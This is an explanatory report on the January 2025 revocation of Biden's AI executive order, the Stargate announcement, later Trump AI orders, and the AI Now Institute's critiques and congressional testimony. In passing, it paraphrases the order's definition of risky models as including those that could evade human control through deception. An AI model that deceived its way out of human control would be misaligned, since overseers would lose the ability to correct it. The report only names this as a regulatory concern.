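# The AI Now Institute's response to Trump's January 2025 revocation of Biden's AI executive order

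## What Trump revoked and announced in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in 2023 to govern how the United States develops and uses artificial intelligence. The next day, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House as they announced Stargate, a private venture to build data centers. On January 23, he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American "dominance" in AI official policy. The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, later saw the three events as a single shift in which the government dropped its conditions on AI companies while backing the infrastructure they need.

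The AI Now Institute says it was founded in 2017 and has operated independently since mid-2022. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West led it in 2025 as co-executive directors. It accepts no corporate donations, including from tech companies, and is funded by foundation grants. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a critic's profile of the group, lists the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation among its funders. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, invited AI Now's leaders to advise it on AI. The institute's main concern is corporate power: commercial surveillance, the industry's concentration in very few companies, and how little those companies answer to the public. That concern made it likely to consider an order about safety reports together with an announcement about data centers.

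### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, dated October 30, 2023, set out eight principles, ranging from safety and privacy to workers' rights and civil rights. Under one principle close to AI Now's own interests, agencies were to address the risk that dominant firms use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data to disadvantage competitors. But the principles applied only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and most of the order's practical effect came from the specific tasks listed after them.

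The best known of these is a reporting duty in section 4.2, which rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that help determine its outputs), and is good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

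A company under this duty had to disclose its current and planned training runs and how it protected them. It had to say who owned and held the model's parameters and how the parameters were secured. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives.

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so Biden added provisional thresholds based on computing power. The reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report the location and total capacity of any cluster in a single data center that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would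 take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

All of this was disclosure. Nothing in section 4.2 required a company to get permission before it trained or released a model.

Commerce only partly implemented the duty. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and surveys the defense industry, ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule on September 9 of that year (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). The law firm Covington & Burling noted on its blog, Inside Government Contracts (2024), that the bureau had already sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developers, and described the proposed rule as a quarterly obligation. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

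The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that writes technical guidelines, had 270 days to produce, among other things, a generative-AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, procedures for red-team testing, and an initiative on benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities. The Treasury had to publish advice for banks on AI-related cybersecurity, and the White House science office had to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Commerce had to report on ways of labeling AI-made content and propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

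The order also led to two memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on the government's own use of AI. According to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, came out in March 2024, and M-24-18, on how they buy it, in October 2024. Agencies had to identify uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, follow minimum practices for those uses, and check AI products properly before buying them, according to Mintz's *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments*. If an agency could not show that a tool was not harming the public, it had to stop using it, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*. One example they give of the tools Biden's policies aimed to curb is face recognition tied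 to wrongful arrests of Black men.

### January 20: the revocation

Trump revoked the AI order in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it as item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump later counted 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on the list. In the opening section of *Executive Order 14148*, he justifies the whole list by attacking diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but gives no reason specific to AI.

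The clearest thing to end that day was the reporting duty. It had been in effect until that Monday, according to an Associated Press story, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. The story adds that little is publicly known about how the confidential exchanges between companies and government had worked. That makes the size of the loss hard to judge. The government gave up a legal power to demand test results from the makers of the most powerful models, but outsiders cannot tell how much it had learned by using that power. The proposed quarterly rule stalled too. A general freeze on new regulations, which Trump issued the same day, halted it along with the proposed rule for cloud companies, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* explains. (Americans for Responsible Innovation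 is a nonprofit that works on AI policy.)

Agencies had already done much of the rest, and revoking the order did not withdraw the documents they had published. Mintz counted more than 60 studies, reports, guidance documents and councils that agencies had published or created under Biden's order. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Associated Press that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded." The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* similarly concluded that the repeal in itself "had little substantive impact." Wiley, however, noted that a few of the order's deadlines fell in 2025.

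A third group of programs and policies was unfinished but still in place: the two OMB memos, an October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security agencies, and a pilot program that gave researchers access to computing power and data. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected staff to continue existing projects in the research pilot, perhaps without taking on new ones. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, told O'Brien and Parvini that work on Biden's other AI policies had already stopped at some agencies by January 23.

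The AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST that tests advanced models, survived the repeal of Executive Order 14110 because the Commerce Department had created it under older legal authority, but the repeal weakened the justification for its work. Biden's administration announced the institute one day after he signed the order, and many people thought the order had created it.

### January 21: Stargate

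Stargate is a company set up to build data centers for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In the statement *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank said the company intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman.

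Fortune (2025) described Stargate's first $100 billion as private capital, and *Unravelling the Stargate spin*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, said the project involved no US government spending. It was unclear whether the private money existed yet. Transformer cited reports that OpenAI and SoftBank had each committed $19 billion and that Oracle and MGX would add $7 billion between them. That total of $45 billion left more than half of the first $100 billion to come from other investors and debt, and neither OpenAI nor SoftBank had its own share in cash. Transformer said the remaining $400 billion looked like "more of a hope than a reality". Elon Musk, then a Trump adviser and a rival of OpenAI, posted that "they don't actually have the money." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Musk was wrong.

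Builders broke ground at the project's first site, in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024. Trump called the investment "a resounding declaration of confidence in America's potential under a new president", but *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025), an NPR story on Michigan Public, pointed out that work in Texas was well underway before he took office. An OpenAI spokesperson gave the election partial credit, saying that a deal of this size came together only afterwards because investors had grown more enthusiastic.

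Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office. At the Stargate event, he said, "I'm gonna help a lot through emergency declarations". He wanted the companies to be able to generate electricity at their own plants. Two days later, he told the World Economic Forum that he would use the emergency to approve power plants himself, without years of waiting. It matters for AI Now's argument that federal support for Stargate in that first week consisted of a promise of faster permits and a presidential endorsement, without a subsidy.

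### January 23: Executive Order 14179

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

Trump told his science adviser, his national security adviser, and his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the venture capitalist David Sacks, to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. The responsible agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy or might hinder it, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, they were to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

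The order gave the OMB director 60 days, until March 24, to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary". The three officials had 180 days, until July 22, to give Trump a plan for achieving the policy, which became the AI Action Plan. The Council on Foreign Relations described the review of Biden-era actions as a 180-day review too, but the order sets no end date for it and requires only that it start immediately.

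Trump named no Biden-era rule that he wanted gone apart from the two memos. Gastfriend called the order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Biden, called it "backward looking" because it directed agencies to review programs that she said were already helping people.

### The Biden order that Trump kept

On January 14, six days before leaving office, Biden had signed a second major AI order, *Executive Order 14141* (White House, 2025). He told the Defense and Energy departments each to find, if possible, at least three sites on federal land that private companies could lease to build large AI data centers. The aim was to have them running by the end of 2027.

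The two departments were to attach many duties to the leases, as far as the law and national security allowed. A company would have to secure enough new clean power to match its data center's use hour by hour. It would also have to pay the full cost of the project, including new transmission lines and the market price of the land, and sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute for joint research on and evaluation of the models it developed or ran there. When choosing among applicants, the departments were also to weigh labor standards and plans to keep other customers' electricity bills from rising. AI Now calls duties like these "conditionalities", meaning obligations that a company takes on in return for public support.

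Trump left this order in place until July 23, 2025, when he revoked it through the White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025). Asked about it on January 21, he did not seem familiar with it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but he said he would not rescind it. "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," he said. His remarks dealt with the land and not with the duties. Those duties remained in force on paper, so the claim that Trump stripped away public conditions in January 2025 fits the rules on AI models better than the rules on data centers.

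### The administration's reasons

Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign. The Republican platform of July 2024 said that Biden's order "hinders AI innovation" and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. A White House fact sheet from January 23, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), repeats both complaints in more official language. It describes the order's requirements for companies as "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat to American technological leadership, and it calls for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The fact sheet also wrongly credits Executive Order 14179 with the revocation. That order refers to Biden's order as already revoked, and Trump confirmed in a letter to Congress that March, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*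 (2025), that Executive Order 14148 had revoked it.

The complaint about burden had supporters in the industry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump backer, warned in 2024 against "onerous regulation" at home while China pushed ahead, and some Republicans in Congress thought the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting safety data. But it is a strong complaint to make about an order whose main direct requirement for AI companies was to file reports, and only on the largest models and clusters. Most of the other work fell to agencies. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale and an enthusiastic guest at the inauguration, called the order too long, but declined to say what in it was harmful and said his side strongly agreed with parts of it.

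The ideological complaint is easier to connect to Biden's order, which listed "equity and civil rights" among its eight principles and told agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. Trump was ending policies of this sort across the government that week. Biden's order did not restrict what people or chatbots could say.

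## What AI Now said about the revocation, January to June 2025

AI Now had welcomed Executive Order 14110 in 2023. *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*, a press extract on AI Now's website, quotes Sarah Myers West, then the institute's managing director. She told a reporter it was great to see the White House lead on "the issues that matter most to the public", and named labor, civil rights, privacy and competition. She also wanted strong enforcement because companies were trying to "set a self-regulatory tone", and said industry "cannot be left to lead the conversation" about AI's effects on the public.

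She added that policymakers could not deal with AI's future risks without dealing with its present ones. Her quoted remarks do not mention the duty to report safety tests, the part of the order that ended most clearly in January 2025. She liked the order's attention to workers, rights and markets, and AI Now showed the same preference in its later account of the revocation.

### The week of January 20

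The AI Now Institute has no known statement on the revocation from the week it happened. Its list of announcements has no entries between December 12, 2024 and February 10, 2025, though a staff member may have spoken to a reporter in that time. The institute published its fullest known account of the repeal in June, after watching Trump's AI policy for more than four months.

Other critics were quicker. Alondra Nelson, Biden's former science-office head and a fellow at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, responded on the day of the repeal in the center's *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. She also argued to the press that people need to see their worries about AI addressed before they will adopt the tools that businesses are building. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Americans have "some of the highest rates of mistrust of AI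 in the developed ...".

On January 31, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) called the removal of the safeguards "irresponsible". It saw no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had slowed the spread of AI. It described Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and said the tech leaders close to him supported it. EPIC mistakenly attributed the repeal to the January 23 order, as the White House did in its fact sheet.

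Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, criticized Stargate instead. He said in Common Dreams (2025) that even if the companies had structured the venture to avoid antitrust enforcement, "it plainly will concentrate power in a small number of corporate hands". This is the January reaction closest to AI Now's later argument, and AI Now lists him among the people who contributed to its June report or gave feedback on it.

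People outside the advocacy groups also saw the link between fewer safeguards and more support. On January 21, in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* on the legal-analysis site Lawfare, Frazier (2025) predicted that the new administration would focus less on safeguards and more on "seeding further AI development". AI Now's contribution was to explain where this pattern came from and who gained by it, rather than to discover it.

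### February to May

Kak and Myers West (2025) gave parts of that explanation in February, without mentioning the revocation, in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*. They wrote it from the AI Action Summit in Paris, which they attended as delegates. They said the "false urgency of the global AI arms race" was about to push aside the summit's goal of AI in the public interest. They also said that industry and the governments courting it were setting the terms of the race in private, and that a handful of companies controlled both the infrastructure and the routes to customers.

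They supported the French government's plan for a decentralized, open AI ecosystem, but expected it to fail unless France also confronted a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". They wanted workers to have a decisive say in how employers use AI, and governments to keep the growth of AI infrastructure within what the planet can sustain. They didn't mention Trump's orders or Stargate, though Trump had hosted the Stargate announcement less than three weeks earlier and it would have been an obvious example of that growth.

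Four days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with a defense laboratory. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the security risks of advanced models. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear these systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluators, insulated from partnerships with industry. Khlaaf discussed only the British institute, although the repeal had just weakened the position of its American equivalent.

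The White House took public comments from February 6 to March 15 on the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered on January 23. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 of them. It is unclear whether AI Now submitted one. By May the institute was opposing a proposed ban on state AI laws, which Kak testified against in Congress.

### The argument of *Artificial Power*

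*Artificial Power*, published on June 3, 2025, by Kate Brennan, AI Now's associate director, with Kak and Myers West, discusses the revocation as part of a longer history that begins well before Trump's second term. Its three chapters on that history cover infrastructure, rivalry with China and regulation.

Brennan and colleagues argue that Biden was already promoting the AI industry. They point to his AI order, his October 2024 memorandum on national security and his limits on chip exports, which together committed the government to using AI widely, helping companies build infrastructure and holding back China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that October for full-speed American investment in AI. A pilot program that gave researchers computing power began as a counterweight to the concentration of resources in a few companies, but the memorandum turned it into a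 project for national competitiveness.

The support came with what AI Now calls conditionalities, such as using renewable energy and complying with security measures. These were about as much as companies like OpenAI were prepared to accept in return for government help. Trump then "escalated support for the AI industry" and, AI Now argues, rolled back Biden's conditions by repealing the AI order and replacing it with a "blanket assertion" that the United States would keep its dominance in AI.

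Government support for AI continued without the duties. Brennan and colleagues cite the Energy Department's list of sixteen federal sites suitable for data centers and an April 2025 order expanding coal mining, which Trump justified partly by AI's demand for power. They expect the public to pay through taxes and higher energy bills, and they call public investment in AI infrastructure "at best a hedge, and at worst a subsidy" for risky private bets. They also think the stock market makes the support hard to withdraw. Seven technology companies made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500 share index, partly because of the AI boom, so a collapse would hurt far more people than the companies' own investors. The chapter is titled "Too Big to Fail" for this reason.

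The justification for both moves is rivalry with China. Since the mid-2010s, according to the report, people with a stake in the industry have fought regulation by arguing that it would help China in a race with the United States. Their targets have included a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. In what AI Now calls "AI arms race 2.0", the idea of a race is also used to justify investment, subsidies and export controls, with help for American companies presented as a matter of national security.

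Brennan and colleagues also criticize Biden in the report. They call his overall position on AI "far-from-coherent" and complain that most safety work of the period was voluntary and led by industry. But they describe Executive Order 14110 and the budget office's memo on government AI as "bright spots" because the two documents set terms for the AI that agencies use and buy, which gave people a way to hold agencies and vendors to account.

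AI Now gives no such praise to the reporting duty for the largest models, although that duty was mandatory, unlike the voluntary safety work it criticizes. Its regret over the repeal is therefore mostly about something other than what stopped on January 20.

### Which conditions Trump dropped, and when

The claim that Trump removed the conditions and kept the support is roughly right for 2025 as a whole but much less accurate for January. The first problem is the word "conditionalities".

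The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 applied to every developer above the threshold, including those that had never received anything from the government, so it was not a condition of public help. The clean-energy duties were such a condition, but they belonged to Executive Order 14141, which Trump had not yet revoked when *Artificial Power* came out in June. *Artificial Power* does not discuss that order in its main text on industrial policy, even though Biden used the order to tell the Energy Department to look for data-center sites of the kind the report mentions.

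The government's rules for its own use of AI are a better fit, because a company had to pass certain checks to sell to an agency, and the sale was a form of government support. These rules also stayed in force after January 20. On January 23, Trump ordered the budget office to revise them, and it issued new memos in April. Brennan and colleagues treat these events as one when they write that Trump "gutted" Biden's order on his first day and replaced it with his own.

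By AI Now's own standard, the April memos matter more than the revocation because they replaced the rules it had admired. AI Now gives them a single sentence in its chapter on regulation, saying that they "do little to impose accountability on AI systems" and aim to speed up government purchases of AI. It doesn't name a safeguard that the budget office removed or discuss any that the office kept, so the most important piece of evidence for its argument is only asserted.

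In the same report, Brennan and colleagues expect the Trump administration to want closer service to the state from the companies in return for its support, above all on national security. They note that Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and that Meta had offered its models for national security work the previous November. If companies must show such loyalty to stay in favor, Trump's support has conditions too. These are informal and protect the state's interests, whereas Biden's protected workers, the climate and people subject to automated decisions. That is arguably a worse bargain from AI Now's point of view, but it is a different complaint from saying that the conditions disappeared.

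### Stargate as a bailout and a cartel

AI Now's case also depends on how much government support for AI there was to keep. The institute argues in its report that industrial policy for AI either guarantees customers through government purchasing or helps "underwrite and attract continued investment", as with Stargate. It compares this approach to the rescues of banks and car companies, calling it "akin to industry bailouts", but says AI is more speculative and its public value unproven.

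In a bailout, the government provides money or guarantees to companies whose investments have gone bad. In January 2025 no investment had gone bad yet, and Stargate's money was private. Brennan and colleagues themselves list the venture among "private investment plans" in the next chapter. The faster permits Trump had promised are worth a lot of money to a builder, but they do not require taxpayers to cover its losses.

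A weaker version of the comparison is more convincing. If a few companies account for much of the stock market and the government has declared their success a national priority, investors may reasonably expect a rescue in a crisis and take larger risks because of it. The public could also pay through electricity bills without Congress voting on a subsidy. These are forecasts, though, and AI Now concedes in the chapter on regulation that Trump's "tangible industrial AI policy moves remain to be seen". In June 2025, the evidence was stronger for the argument about lost rules than for the one about new support.

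The report's other charge against Stargate is that it "arguably cements monopoly dominance by a cartel of US-based firms". This description fits poorly. Two of the four initial equity funders were foreign: SoftBank is Japanese and MGX is Emirati. A cartel is usually a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves, whereas Stargate brought together an AI developer, a cloud company and two investors. Google, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, all main players in AI by the report's own account, were not among the funders. "Cements" also implies that the promised money would arrive, which was far from certain. Weissman's claim in January that the venture would concentrate power in few hands is more modest and easier to defend.

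In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match leading American ones with far less computing power. Brennan and colleagues take this as proof that AI companies could have chosen a cheaper path. They write that the companies instead committed further to size, but they also get the timing wrong when they say OpenAI announced Stargate "within weeks of the DeepSeek announcement."

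DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, according to CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University. Stargate followed one day later but was not a response to R1. Its backers had been preparing for much longer. *The Oval Office ‘Stargate Project’ reveal was just more tech industry genuflecting* (2025), an article in the business magazine Fast Company, reports that OpenAI and Oracle were already building data centers together. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said they had broken ground on ten. SoftBank had wanted to invest in OpenAI since 2023, and its chief executive had pledged $100 billion in December.

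A better example appears elsewhere in the same chapter. After the news about DeepSeek, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that more efficient AI would bring "exponentially more demand". That does show an executive concluding from a cheaper method that the world would need more AI infrastructure.

### China and the word "deregulation"

The claim about China is sounder, but it doesn't explain why Trump dropped the conditions Biden had attached to helping the industry. By AI Now's own account, Biden set those conditions even though he also used the rivalry with China to justify the help. Trump's dislike of regulation must therefore explain most of the change.

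The rivalry with China does not always serve the companies, either. Brennan and colleagues call it a "double-edged sword", because limits on chip exports closed a huge market to American suppliers and left Nvidia and Oracle, a founder of Stargate, "deeply unhappy". If the government were using China purely as an excuse to please the industry, it would probably not have kept rules that cost some of the industry's biggest companies so much.

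Export controls are also a reason to be careful with the word "deregulation". Mintz wrote in January that Trump's first three actions on AI laid the foundation for a "new deregulatory approach". That phrase fits the loss of the reporting duty, but the government is still intervening heavily in the AI market, with different aims. It decides which countries may buy chips, offers federal land for data centers and promises emergency powers to get power plants built.

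AI Now had largely made this point by June 2025. In its chapter on China, subtitled "From Deregulation to Industrial Policy", it says that current measures "go far beyond deregulation". It still calls the political climate "deregulatory" in the next chapter, which is reasonable if the word refers only to rules that protect the public from AI companies. It acknowledges as an exception that Trump's administration continued the antitrust cases it had inherited against Google and Meta, but doubts that these will do much to weaken the companies' power over AI.

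People who welcomed the repeal described Biden's order differently. John Villasenor of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Alabama Public Radio (2025) that he expected Trump to move away from what he called the "fear-based" narrative of the Biden White House. The law firm Davis Polk was closer to AI Now. Its *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development* (2025) says Biden had meant to support innovation and competition, but within guardrails. *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to those guardrails. It describes the order as a "top-down, one-size-fits-all measure" that threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the officials meant to regulate them.

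AI Now shares AEI's worry about capture. Brennan and colleagues complain that the British and American safety institutes set many testing standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic, or let the companies set them. AEI wanted the order gone, while AI Now wants binding rules that the industry does not help to write. The repeal was a poor remedy for capture on either view, because it ended the reports that companies had to file but left in place the American safety institute, where AI Now thought companies had too much influence.

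## The fight over state AI laws and the AI Action Plan

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision on state AI laws to the tax and spending package that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. When Congress preempts, or overrides, state law, it usually sets a federal standard to replace it, but this provision contained none.

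Under the ban, states could still have enforced laws that treat AI like any other technology, such as general rules against fraud, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, told anyone who thought the ban would void consumer protection law to "read the freaking bill". He said the ban was in a budget package because his party wanted to spend $500 million on bringing AI into the federal government, and he thought state legislation would get in the way.

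Funding AI while removing public rules illustrates AI Now's argument better than anything Trump did in January.

### Kak's testimony

A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on May 21, a week after the full committee approved the ban. Of the four witnesses, only Amba Kak opposed the ban. The others came from the US Chamber of Commerce, the free-market R Street Institute and the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The official transcript is *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026).

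Kak told the members that Congress had failed to regulate Big Tech for more than a decade and that AI was a continuation of "Silicon Valley's sins of the past". She said the same companies controlled what smaller AI firms need and how they reach customers. She accepted the idea of a race, which AI Now had criticized in Paris in February, but wanted "a race to the top rather than the bottom".

Most of her evidence concerned harm to individuals. A 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. A scammer used a cloned voice to pose as a Texas grandmother's grandson and ask for bail money. Automated systems cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. State agencies ran the Arkansas and Michigan systems, which makes those examples awkward for a defense of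 the states. But they support one part of her case, since the ban would also have covered state rules on how governments use AI.

She did not mention the revocation of Executive Order 14110 in her spoken statement or her answers. She mentioned Stargate once, to say that data centers were spreading without basic reporting on their power and water use. She came closest to AI Now's argument about industrial policy when a Republican asked how else the country might fund AI. She questioned spending billions, "including in public money", on AI infrastructure in the hope of curing cancer while the National Institutes of Health faced $4 billion in cuts.

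It made sense for her to leave out the revocation, because the reports that companies filed under Biden's order were about the most powerful models and dangers such as biological weapons, and would not have helped a teenager talking to a chatbot. But she could have argued that the states mattered more now that the White House had withdrawn federal safeguards. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, came closer to making that argument. In a statement that a colleague read out, he complained that the administration was "weakening or rescinding existing measures" that protected consumers.

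### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the ban pointed to the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators had introduced since January. Adam Thierer of R Street said the bills did not even share a definition of "artificial intelligence". Supporters argued that small startups, unlike large companies, couldn't afford lawyers for fifty sets of rules. Thierer cited as precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet while the market grew. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, also now supported a federal moratorium. He had signed the country's first broad AI law in 2024 but complained that it created "a complex compliance regime".

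In a separate statement on the ban, Kak and Myers West called the "patchwork" complaint "not grounded in fact". They said two-thirds of states had laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography and half had laws on deceptive election material. At least eleven had introduced bills on health insurers that use AI to deny claims, and Tennessee and California protected artists from unauthorized copies of their likeness. Kak told Congress that measures like these should be a floor for regulation.

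The figure of 1,000 bills exaggerates the burden, because most bills never become law. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House executive order moves to restrict state AI legislation* (2025) counts just over 100 AI-related laws that 38 states adopted in 2025. But AI Now's list of narrow laws doesn't settle the dispute, which was over broad laws like Colorado's. Few people objected to the deepfake laws, and the House had just passed a national law on intimate deepfakes by 409 votes to 2. Kak defended Colorado's law as "the stuff of common sense", since it required disclosures and impact assessments in high-stakes settings, but she did not address the second thoughts of the governor who had signed it.

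She had a better answer on small companies, which she said buy AI as well as build it and need protection from sellers who make false claims. Those that build on a larger company's model also need that company to tell them how it works. The argument about startups also supports uniform rules, which the ban did not provide. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, who wanted a single federal framework, told the committee that mandatory disclosures would be acceptable if kept minimal.

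Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed the ban and proposed a federal transparency requirement instead. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, AI Now's Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) welcomed his opposition but warned that a weak federal law could be as harmful as none if it stopped states from going further. They recalled that several tech companies began to endorse regulation of face recognition in 2019, when activists were calling for bans. Washington State then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that made audits optional and let the police keep using the technology.

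AI Now wanted outright bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before release, limits on collecting personal data, and antitrust enforcement. It considered disclosure "necessary, and urgent" but far from enough. This helps explain why it showed so little regret over losing the reporting duty in Biden's order, which required only disclosure.

### The ban fails in the Senate

The House passed the package on May 22, the day after Kak testified. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban to fit the rules for budget bills, tying it to federal money for broadband. Senators then negotiated over a shorter version. Kak called the proposal's message to the states "unconscionable on any timescale" in an interview excerpted on the institute's website as *The GOP bill that would unleash AI is getting closer to passing*.

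On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, failed. The Center for American Progress (2025) blames "serious drafting flaws and procedural issues", including vague language that made the ban broader than its sponsors admitted.

AI Now was also one of many opponents of the ban. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress against it, and the House hearing record includes letters or statements from the National Conference of State Legislatures, Consumer Reports, EPIC and Public Citizen. Kak argued against the ban before the committee responsible for it. There is no sign that her testimony changed a vote in the House, and the Senate's decision had causes outside AI Now's control.

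### The AI Action Plan and the orders of July 23

Three weeks later, on July 23, the White House published the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. The plan, titled *Winning the Race*, lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies to speed up AI development, build infrastructure and promote American AI abroad. The plan also revived the campaign against state laws in a milder form. Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI-related money, and to limit funds if those rules might make the spending less effective. The White House added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not define the word.

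Trump signed three executive orders the same day. The most important for AI Now's argument was Executive Order 14318, on data centers. It shortened environmental reviews and opened federal land to large projects, including AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also directed the Commerce Department to set up financial support, possibly including loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. The order revoked Biden's Executive Order 14141, ending the clean-power and model-testing requirements for companies that built on federal sites.

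This is the strongest evidence for AI Now's claim about conditions and support. In January, Trump had offered Stargate encouragement and faster permits. Now he was offering the industry land and possibly public money, while removing conditions on the use of that land. *Artificial Power* had described this pattern seven weeks earlier.

In the second order, Trump told the Commerce Department to help groups of companies export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, with federal financing for the packages the department chose. The third dealt with what he called "woke AI". Agencies could buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and a vendor that broke the terms could have to pay to remove its product. This requirement is a conditionality in AI Now's sense of the word, and Trump put it in place of Biden's conditions on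 rights and safety.

### "Written by Big Tech interests"

The day before the official plan appeared, more than 90 organizations published a rival statement, the People's AI Action Plan. AI Now "helped lead the effort", according to *Trump’s AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*, a press extract on its site. Common Dreams lists Color of Change, Friends of the Earth, National Nurses United and the Open Markets Institute among the other groups behind it. The signatories also included the American Federation of Teachers and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice.

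The statement contained little policy detail. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the statement's aims as "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". EPIC said the supporting groups all had "concrete, actionable ideas" of their own. The statement's breadth probably allowed nurses, climate groups and antitrust campaigners to sign it, but it also meant that the statement offered a set of goals, while the White House plan gave agencies dozens of specific instructions.

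In Public Citizen's launch release on July 22, before the final text of the official plan was public, Kak and Myers West said it was "written by Big Tech interests" who wanted companies to use AI on the public, rather than the public to use it. The coalition's statement, on the AI Now Institute's website, described the plan as "written by and for tech billionaires", based on the industry's lobbying and press reports of what the plan would contain. Myers West used the same words after publication, in the AI Now Institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations*. The charge therefore began as a prediction, and AI Now did not revise it after the plan was published.

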